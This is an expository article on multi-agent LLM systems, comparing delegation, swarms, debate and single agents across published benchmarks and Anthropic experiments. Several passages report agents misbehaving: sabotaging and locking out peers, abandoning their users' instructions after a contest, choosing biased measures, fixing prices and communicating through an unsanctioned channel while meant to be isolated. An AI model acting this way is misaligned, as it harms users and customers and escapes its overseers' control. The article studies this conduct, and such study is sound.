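Many systems have a main agent that starts workers. Barbaste and colleagues see this as strong evidence of convergent evolution, but their own findings weaken the argument. The instructions for main agents in Hermes include a credit to another product they were modeled on, OpenHands' delegation tool closely resembles Claude Code's, and Codex's developers copied much of Claude Code's vocabulary for extensions. Developers who copy one another can end up with the same design even if it is not the best one. The researchers also did not measure how well any of the systems perform.

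### What a brief leaves out

In his June 2025 essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives the example of an agent building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. The main agent asks one sub-agent for the background and another for the bird. The first produces scenery in the style of Super Mario, and the second produces a bird that neither looks nor moves like the one in the game. The main agent then has to combine two parts that don't fit.

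According to Yan, every action involves decisions that no brief specifies, and agents without access to each other's work will make conflicting decisions. Sending both sub-agents the user's original request doesn't solve the problem, because neither receives the other's decisions. Yan recommended a single agent that works through the task in one continuous context. For tasks too long for one context window, he suggested using a separate model to compress the history.

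The same can happen with the three companies if Alder's accounting year ends in June and Cedar's in December. One sub-agent may report figures for the accounting year while another recalculates them for the calendar year. The comparison would then be wrong even though each report is correct. A single agent would have both annual reports in its context window and might notice the mismatch.

But a single agent with a compressed history can lose the same information. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, point out that errors in a compressed history go unnoticed, later steps build on them, and nobody can repair them once the original text is gone. Delegation is safer in one respect, because the main agent keeps its own history and can send a second brief. Yan's argument is strongest when several agents write parts of one product. When sub-agents only look things up, a conflict between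 them usually affects a few figures, which the main agent can ask about.

Cognition's own products later moved in this direction. In October 2025 it released a sub-agent that searches a codebase and returns the relevant files and lines to the main agent, which makes the changes. Because this sub-agent only reads, it can't make changes that conflict with the main agent's. Anthropic's position in 2025 was also closer to Yan's than his title suggests. The company advised against multi-agent systems for work in which all agents need the same context, and noted that most coding tasks have fewer independent parts than research.

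### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic built its 2025 research system for questions with many independent parts. The main agent first writes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. The main agent then usually starts three to five sub-agents at once. After reading their reports, it either starts more sub-agents or passes the findings to a separate agent that adds citations. Running sub-agents and their tool calls in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

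The first briefs that Anthropic's main agent wrote were too short. When it told sub-agents to "research the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then told the main agent to give every sub-agent a goal, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

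The main agent was also bad at judging how much work a question needed, and early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple one, so Anthropic put rules into the prompt. Looking up a simple fact should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research more than ten sub-agents. Under these rules, the question about Alder, Birch and Cedar would take three sub-agents and 30 to 45 calls in total.

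With Claude Opus 4 as the main agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test, a relative gain that would raise a score of 40 to about 76. But going by Anthropic's general estimates, it would also have used nearly four times as many tokens. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic concludes that such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem, so the 90.2% gain is weak evidence about whether dividing the work helps in itself.

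The main agent in this system had to wait for every sub-agent in a group to finish and couldn't correct one that went wrong. Newer products have partly removed these limits. In Barbaste and colleagues' study, Hermes and OpenCode can run sub-agents in the background and deliver their reports as new messages, and the main agent in Codex can send messages to a sub-agent while it works.

### Learning to delegate from examples

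Detailed prompts help only if the model acts on them. Lan and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open 30-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained for web research, in their harness, which included instructions to delegate, but the model never called a sub-agent. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, did delegate in the same harness. Adding only the delegation tool raised its score on 200 BrowseComp questions from 47.7% to 50.0%, a gain that may be due to chance, while the full instructions raised it to 57.7%.

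To teach the smaller model, Lan and colleagues recorded models working through questions from two open collections in the harness. In one set-up, the same model served as main agent and sub-agent, and the researchers kept the records of both roles. In the other, they paired a strong main agent with weaker sub-agents and kept only the main agent's records. Because the weaker sub-agents' reports were unreliable, the main agent had to divide the work more carefully and check more of the results, and the researchers wanted the trained model to do the same.

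The training data included a main agent's record only if its final answer was correct, and a sub-agent's record only if its main agent had succeeded. It also excluded runs with invented citations or repeated identical calls. Tongyi DeepResearch then learned to reproduce the remaining records. As in other training with tools, a mask excluded the results of calls, here the sub-agents' reports, from the main agent's loss.

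This filter selects for correct answers, and only indirectly for good delegation. It keeps a run with a pointless sub-agent if the answer is right, and discards a run with an excellent report on Birch if the main agent later makes a mistake about Cedar.

The table gives BrowseComp scores in percent. Some tests used only 200 of the benchmark's 1,266 questions, but the original model scored almost the same on those 200 as on the full set.

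| Model and set-up | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch, one agent | All | 43.4 |
| SearchSwarm, with sub-agents | All | 68.1 |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini, with context management | All | 67.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, one agent | 200 | 43.5 |
| SearchSwarm, without sub-agents | 200 | 52.0 |

About a third of the improvement remains when the trained model can't delegate. Lan and colleagues think this is because the model learned to break a question into parts, which also helps an agent working alone. The other two thirds depend on having sub-agents, which let the system read far more text than fits into one context window. MiroThinker, a model of the same size that manages its context in other ways, does nearly as well. The results show that a small model can learn to delegate, but not that delegation is better than other ways of dealing with a full context window.

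On BrowseComp, more than 70% of the trained main agent's calls went to sub-agents. It most often made three to five of these calls when it answered correctly, and often many more when it answered incorrectly. Harder questions probably cause both the extra calls and the errors.

### Learning to delegate by trial and error

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train its open model Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026. The *Kimi K2.5* announcement describes a main agent that can start up to 100 sub-agents, whose roles no developer defines in advance. Together, the sub-agents can take up to 1,500 steps.

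Moonshot trained only the main agent and kept the sub-agents frozen. If both learned at once, it would be hard to tell which was responsible for a result. The main agent might give the right answer about the three companies even though the sub-agent on Cedar had misread a figure, and rewarding every agent would then reinforce the misreading. Frozen sub-agents also behave consistently, so the main agent doesn't have to adapt to changes in their behavior.

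The training questions are suited to delegation but contain no instruction to delegate. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), some require searching many independent sources, and others require following several lines of reasoning and combining them late. Others involve analysing long documents or downloading many files. A single agent can hardly finish these tasks within the limits on steps and tool calls.

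Even so, the main agent tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". Zhu and colleagues describe a similar complaint from developers, whose supposed main agents did most of the reasoning internally and delegated little. Moonshot's answer is a reward with three parts, which the Prompt Engineering Guide, a teaching website, summarises. In symbols, the reward is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

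The first part, r_parallel, rewards the main agent for running sub-agents in parallel. By itself, this would teach it to start useless sub-agents just to get the reward, so the second part, r_finish, rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. The third, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. The weights on the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training. By the end only the final result counts, and a model that has learned when delegation improves it still has a reason to delegate.

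Moonshot also counts steps in a way that makes empty delegation pointless. It adds up the main agent's steps and, for each round t of delegation, those of the slowest sub-agent only:

critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

Suppose the main agent takes 3 steps, and the sub-agents for Alder, Birch and Cedar take 8, 12 and 10. The total is 33 steps, but only 15 are critical: the main agent's 3 plus the longest sub-agent's 12. If the main agent instead gives all the work to one sub-agent and starts two others that do nothing, there are 3 + 30 = 33 critical steps. Under a limit on critical steps, the main agent can therefore fit in more total steps only by actually dividing the work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), an outside review, also describes the measure as a penalty for fake parallel work.

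However, the measure reflects waiting time, not cost. A hundred parallel sub-agents taking ten steps each add 1,000 billed steps but only ten critical steps, so training with this measure does little to limit the number of sub-agents.

On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent with no way to shorten its history and 78.4% with the swarm, the figure Lan and colleagues list for the model. But a single agent that discarded its old history when the context window filled up scored 74.9%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from freeing space in the window, as with SearchSwarm, and dividing the work adds at most a few points on this test, though it should help more with speed. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes the next version, K2.6, with up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, and reports that in large searches the swarm needs from a third to less than a quarter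 as many critical steps as a single agent. Outsiders can't check such results by repeating the training because, as the review notes, Moonshot has not published the full data or the experiments that would separate the effect of each part of the reward.

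## Agents that work together as peers

In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic observed that agents cooperate well when they can treat each other as tool calls but have trouble when they have to treat each other as peers.

In the question about Alder, Birch and Cedar, the sub-agent assigned to Birch only has to satisfy its brief. A peer that reads about Birch's purchase has to decide for itself whether to post that information, and the right decision depends on what information the other agents have and what they are looking for. It can't see their histories, so it has to infer from a few messages what they have read, what their goals are and what they will do next.

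Agents that edit the same files can also undo each other's work. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that coding agents have this problem because they share a repository, whereas the sub-agents in Anthropic's research system don't change anything the others depend on. The group expected the same problem with spreadsheets and design files.

Peers may also work together for months. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, began with four agents. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* says the agents share a goal and a group chat. Each has a virtual computer, and memory files make up for the model's lack of memory between requests.

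### Debates, shared workspaces and swarms

In a debate, all the agents answer the same question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A vote or a judge settles the result. The agents exchange only text, so they can't damage each other's work. Suppose two agents name Birch as the fastest-growing company and a third names Alder. The debate helps only if the third agent explains the purchase before it adopts the majority's answer.

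A shared workspace holds files that every agent can change. For software, this is usually a repository managed by Git, a program that records each version of the files. An agent edits its own copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the common version. Git reports a conflict if two agents changed the same lines in different ways, but it merges changes to separate files even if the resulting program doesn't work.

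Agents can avoid such clashes by reserving tasks. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, first tried this with agents of equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. According to ZenML, agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and the others had to wait. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor's experiments eventually had hundreds of agents working on a single project, where they wrote over a million lines of code.

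A swarm is a large group of agents. Moonshot uses the word for a main agent with many sub-agents, but a swarm can also work without a main agent. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one such swarm, from Microsoft Research. Each agent repeatedly reads the goal and the others' progress, claims a piece of work on a shared board, does the work, checks it, and merges it into the common repository. Notes on the board carry labels, such as FACT for a confirmed finding and FAIL for an approach that didn't work. If two agents claim overlapping work, they resolve the overlap by direct message. The harness attaches each message to the result of the recipient's next call to a coordination tool, so messages can arrive in the middle of a task.

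Zhan and colleagues gave the system six hours to rebuild existing programs by running them and observing what they do. On five very large programs, one agent passed an average of 19.3% of the hidden tests, eight agents 20.7%, 32 agents 26.5% and 128 agents 28.8%. On one of them, the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

These comparisons give the swarm and the single agent the same amount of time, but not the same number of tokens. The 128 agents together worked more than a hundred times as long as the single agent and scored about one and a half times as high, so a swarm like this makes sense mainly when a deadline matters more than the cost. The swarm also organised itself less than its description suggests, because every agent received the same written procedure, and the researchers started the agents one at a time,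 30 seconds apart for the first hour, to keep them from claiming the same work. *Agensh* relies on prompts for coordination, while *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) proposes training a swarm so that the agents learn both how to act and which of them should act.

### Searching together and building together

Anthropic compared a coordinated swarm with independent agents in a search for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each of the swarm's 45 agents had its own virtual machine, the same prompt and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. Each independent agent searched an assigned part of the code.

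With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 100,000 per flaw), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 310,000 per flaw). But the independent agents were confined to the core directories, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside them. Without those flaws, the swarm used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

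Much of the swarm's apparent advantage therefore comes from its freedom to choose where to look. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each method found flaws the other missed. The swarm's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Still, this is an easy test of coordination, because an agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' work.

Building a program is harder, since each part has to fit the others. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game for the web. It told some swarms only to form teams, gave others a list of teams to form, and in others made one agent chief executive to assign work to the rest. The choice made little difference, and all the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and a speed people couldn't follow. Appointing a leader evidently isn't enough if the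 leader is no better than the other agents at judging a game.

The models differed in how they worked together. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that were merged by the end, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. The second measure gives more weight to files that the agent mostly wrote itself. For example, if an agent wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A score of zero means the agent shared no files.

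| Claude model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes conflicted |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very little, because agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, most of which were never merged. All three newer models had a high share of their changes merged, but only Sonnet 5 did so while working jointly. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly collaborating, so the share of merged changes is not enough to measure collaboration.

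### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Psychologists use a test called a hidden profile to study how human groups share information. Every member knows some common facts that favour a wrong choice, and each also knows something the others don't. The right choice becomes clear only when the group combines these private facts. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 analysis of many such studies. The analysis found that groups talked much more about the facts everyone already had, and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

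Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the method into a benchmark of 65 tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

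- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway. If S is the set of common facts and uᵢ is the private fact of agent i, each agent starts with S ∪ {uᵢ}, but finding the answer requires S ∪ {u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄}. The agents don't know that their information differs, and none of the private facts seems decisive on its own.

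In tests of 15 models from 2025 or earlier, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best group, all copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Stronger individual reasoning didn't reliably help groups, since versions of GPT-5 did little better than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

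| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Agents exchange key facts and doubts, then vote | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Each agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6 | 98.2 |

Once the facts were shared, both models nearly always drew the right conclusion, so the earlier errors came from not sharing facts rather than from poor reasoning. Posting everything is easy when each agent has eight short facts, but it would be impractical for agents that have each read several annual reports. The third method is therefore more useful in practice. Every agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

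Telling an agent to disagree for the sake of it is less reliable. In a separate test on groups of four, having one agent argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds of discussion and worse with 20, perhaps because the agents kept confirming a wrong consensus.

Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models, in which groups of four chose between two options in decisions such as hiring and investment. In 400 trials per model, most models' groups chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time. This was worse than chance because the facts that all four agents shared favored the wrong option. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time without a special procedure for discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

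An agent that believed every message might do well on this test, but it would be easy to deceive. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent about the liar, but the reports overlapped, so it could have found the liar by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Mythos 5 was therefore better both at accepting a lone agent's evidence and at discounting a bad source.

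### The same model makes the same choice

Copies of one model with similar prompts tend to act alike, even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic started all 30 agents at once, and 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm was free to build anything impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

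Methods that rely on agents checking each other work less well when the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents each choose wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five always make the same choice, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single agent. Copies of the same model fall somewhere in between, because their contexts differ and they pick tokens partly at random.

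Identical choices can also overload a shared resource. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, they all wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. This strategy might have worked for one agent if the others hadn't used it too, but in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Agents that think alike can also cooperate when they should compete. In a simulated market, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still matched each other's public prices to the penny. The agents coordinated successfully, but their customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

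### Agents with different goals

Peers may work for different people, whose requests can conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to translate the same program, on a shared machine, into three different languages. None knew at first that the others existed. All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out.

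Outcomes differed widely between models, each of which was tested in 120 four-hour runs. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting out the others or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and the agents typically cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. But Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 sometimes locked the others out first and agreed to a truce afterwards. The stronger models were quicker to use force and better at ending the conflict, but even a few minutes' lockout could be serious on a real system.

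In several runs, Mythos 5 agents proposed a contest to decide which version performed best, and the agents that lost stopped following their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. A settlement may therefore be unfair even when it is peaceful, and no user had agreed to this one.

Most clashes between requests are less dramatic, and many can be resolved. For example, one developer may want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants an option to reverse the order. A single line of code can do both, but two agents working separately may each replace the line with a version that does only one. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 tasks in which two requests either compete for the same code or need a common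 interface. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, out of the 85 it attempted.

| Arrangement | Competing requests | Common interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two agents that know of each other | 26 | 60 |
| Two agents that can send messages | 20 | 63 |
| Two agents with messages and each other's request | 56 | 83 |
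| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |

Letting agents message each other made little difference by itself, but agents that were also given each other's requests and told to solve both together did almost as well as a single agent. Agents that weren't given the other's request could have asked for it in a message, and most conversations did concern the right piece of code. But agents often read messages too late to help. About a third of the messages went unread, and agents read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit, when each already had its own design. Among the pairs that knew both requests, those that agreed on which agent would write the contested code succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others.

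Working in turn also helped and used about as many tokens as working in parallel, but the second agent has to wait. Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary projects. In the earlier benchmark *CooperBench*, Khatua and Zhu (2026) told agents that they were teammates, but the agents still had success rates 30% lower on average than when one agent did both tasks.

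If unread messages are the problem, the harness can require agents to read them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that placed a group food order for several users. Blocking the order until an agent had read its messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task. For agents that shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities worked better.

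### Copies and strangers

More capable models don't always communicate with each other more. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each copy could test each function at eight points and then had to predict its other values. The copies had a message board, but nobody told them to use it or that they had the same functions. By pooling their results, they could have had up to 40 points per function.

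Perfect predictions scored 1, and always guessing the average scored 0.5. With the board, the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0.629 to 0.943, and those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rose by about 0.1. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing. Claude Fable 5.1 mostly posted its results when it had finished, too late to help the others. In the runs that the researchers examined closely, Argon's agents asked one another to wait to run tests until they had divided them up, while Astra's agents shared what they had found after using seven of their eight tests. Planning early probably explains part of Argon's lead.

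Agents can also find ways to communicate that nobody intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, even though they were meant to be isolated from one another.

Every group in the study by Eichhorn and colleagues was made up of copies of one model, and Anthropic's experiments used only Claude models. Copies share training and habits, which may make it easier for them to find one another and agree on a format. A truce between three Mythos 5 agents may depend on each agent correctly guessing what the others would accept, and a model from another company might refuse the offer or exploit it. But mixed groups could do better in some respects, because different models are less likely to make the same mistake. Tests on copies can't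 show which effect is larger, or whether a model that stays silent among copies of itself would answer a different model.

Paliskara and colleagues tested a wider range of models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four of their simulated settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The agents' faults, such as overriding other users' requests or making unsupported claims about other people, varied considerably between models, so a good result for one company's agents is weak evidence about another's.

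## Whether several agents do better than one

When a team of agents beats a single agent, the extra tokens it spends may explain the result better than the teamwork does.

### Debates and repeated attempts

Five agents that debate a question for two rounds call the model ten times. Researchers have often compared such a debate with one attempt by one agent, which the debate can beat just by having more chances. A fairer comparison is with a single model that answers the question many times, with its most common answer taken as final. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, November 2026), an audit of such comparisons, works out how many answers the single model should get.

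One answer costs c + ℓ tokens, where c is the length of the prompt and ℓ the length of the answer. In a debate with K agents and T rounds, each agent answers once per round, which costs as much as KT separate answers. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest answers of the other K − 1 agents. This adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one answer gives the number of separate answers that the same tokens would buy:

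k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r,  where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ)

With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5 (answers as long as the prompt), k = 10 + 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20. The debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers, although it makes only 10 calls. A third round raises k to 35, or to more than 52 if the agents reread every earlier round instead of only the latest. The formula counts tokens read and tokens written equally, although providers charge more for written ones.

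The audit's clearest example uses 2025 results from Choi et al., a different group from the one behind ToolMATH. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a two-round debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote over the debaters' first answers, given before they had read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time. The discussion therefore used extra tokens and made the result about three points worse.

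Discussion can do harm because agents persuade one another in both directions. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents are right, the expected change in that share is

(1 − p) · a − p · b

which is positive only while p is below a / (a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, this threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, but a group that starts at 80% falls to 78%. The model ignores the fact that real agents may be more likely to switch when more of the others disagree with them.

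In a separate experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, debate 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The debate reached 56.7% accuracy using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 separate answers reached 58.1% using about 14,000. The difference could be due to chance, but debate is unlikely to have an advantage of more than 3.5 points here. All five debaters also settled on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers, so a user who takes agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the debate too much.

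The audit classifies 516 team set-ups from nine published studies. A team brought no gain if a single model did at least as well with no more resources. It brought a gain only if it beat a single model that used at least as many resources. By this rule, 356 set-ups brought no gain, 51 brought a gain, and the published data are insufficient to classify the other 109. These numbers don't represent the field as a whole, since six of the nine studies set out to question multi-agent systems.

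A vote also needs answers that a program can compare. Twenty reports on why Birch grew will use different words, so a program can't just count how many agree. For such tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing the team with several independent attempts plus one final call that reads them all and writes the answer. This is itself a very small team, but it has no rounds of discussion.

### What a message can carry

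Even with equal budgets, there is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, published that April, call the correct answer Y, the full context C, and the messages that agents write from that context M. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

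where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can't carry more about the answer than the context it came from. An agent with the full context could always write the same messages itself and then do whatever the team does with them, so its best possible error rate is no higher than the team's. Once a sub-agent has reduced Birch's annual report to "24%, on strong demand", no amount of reasoning about that sentence will recover the purchase.

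The inequality describes an agent that makes perfect use of its context, and real models don't. An overloaded agent effectively uses only part of its context, C̃. The messages M still can't contain more information about the answer than the full context C, but they may contain more than C̃ if they come from agents with less to read.

Suppose the answer to a question is whether two yes-or-no facts agree, such as whether Alder and Birch both changed auditors or both kept them. A single agent with too much text in its window reads each fact correctly 70% of the time. It answers correctly if it reads both facts right or both wrong, since two errors cancel out:

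0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

That is little better than tossing a coin. Two sub-agents with one short document each might read their facts correctly 95% of the time. If they report what they read, the main agent is right with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 91%. The theorem still holds, because an ideal reader of both documents would be right every time, but neither system has one. Even if one report in five left out the fact and the main agent had to guess it, the team would be right about 76% of the time, still more often than the single agent.

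The gain in this example comes from shorter contexts, not from the number of agents. A single agent that read one document, noted the fact, cleared its context window and then read the other could also reach 91%. This fits the results for Kimi K2.5 on BrowseComp, where discarding old history gave a single agent most of the swarm's gain.

Tran and Kiela tested the theory on questions that require combining several facts, taken from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue. They used four models from 2025 or earlier, two open models and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Every design had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model generates while reasoning before it answers. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers solve them one after another, and a final model call combines the results. In the team with roles, two agents try to solve the question while a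 third collects facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Team with roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 39.8 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

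No design can reason usefully within a limit of 100 tokens. From 500 tokens on, the single agent leads on average, but debate almost matches it by 5,000. One exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate beat the ordinary single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up, with 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000. Asking the single agent to weigh different readings of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so too little reasoning caused much of its deficit.

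The records show some of the loss the theory predicts. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted with a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent solved 124 that the sequential team missed, and the team solved 72 that the single agent missed. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent lost answers in the same way, but in only nine of the 72.

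Tran and Kiela tested what happens when context is hard to use by replacing 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens with blanks or random words. The single agent did better at 30%, and the sequential team did better at 70%. When the researchers instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead, though by less than with clean text. A team therefore seems to help more when the text is misleading than when it merely contains more than the agent needs.

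Tran and Kiela limited how much the models could think but didn't make them use the full allowance, and could measure Gemini's thinking only approximately. They also gave the models no tools, so the results provide little evidence about sub-agents that search the web in parallel.

### Finance, planning and the 45% rule

Kim and colleagues compared their four team designs with a single agent on tasks that do need tools. They used six benchmarks and nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. This gave 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The table shows the single agents' average success and the relative change for teams with a main agent and for teams whose agents worked independently.

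| Benchmark | Task | Single agent (%) | With a main agent | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8 | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office work | 62.9 | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2 | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4 | −19.2% | +1.7% |
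| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −50.3% | −70.0% |

When several agents replaced one, the largest gain in success was from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the largest loss was from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change over all the benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, which is a poor guide to any particular task.

Much of the difference can be explained from the records. When a single agent analysed a merger, it searched the news, then company filings, then other sources one at a time, without covering enough of them. In the team, one agent researched news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on the companies' operations. Each could start without the others' results, and the main agent combined the findings at the end.

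In PlanCraft, an agent makes objects in the computer game Minecraft. A single agent took three turns to make a wall from a stone called diorite. It looked up the recipe, placed six pieces on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team split the same task among one agent that researched the recipe, one that checked the inventory and one that did the crafting. The lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. The agents' messages to each other used up tokens they needed for planning.

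Kim and colleagues describe the reasoning budgets as equal, at an average of 4,800 tokens per task, but their own figures suggest that the teams may have used more. Teams with a main agent succeeded about as often as single agents overall (46.3% against 46.6%) but achieved only about a third as much per token. Extra tokens may therefore explain part of the gain in finance, as they do in debates.

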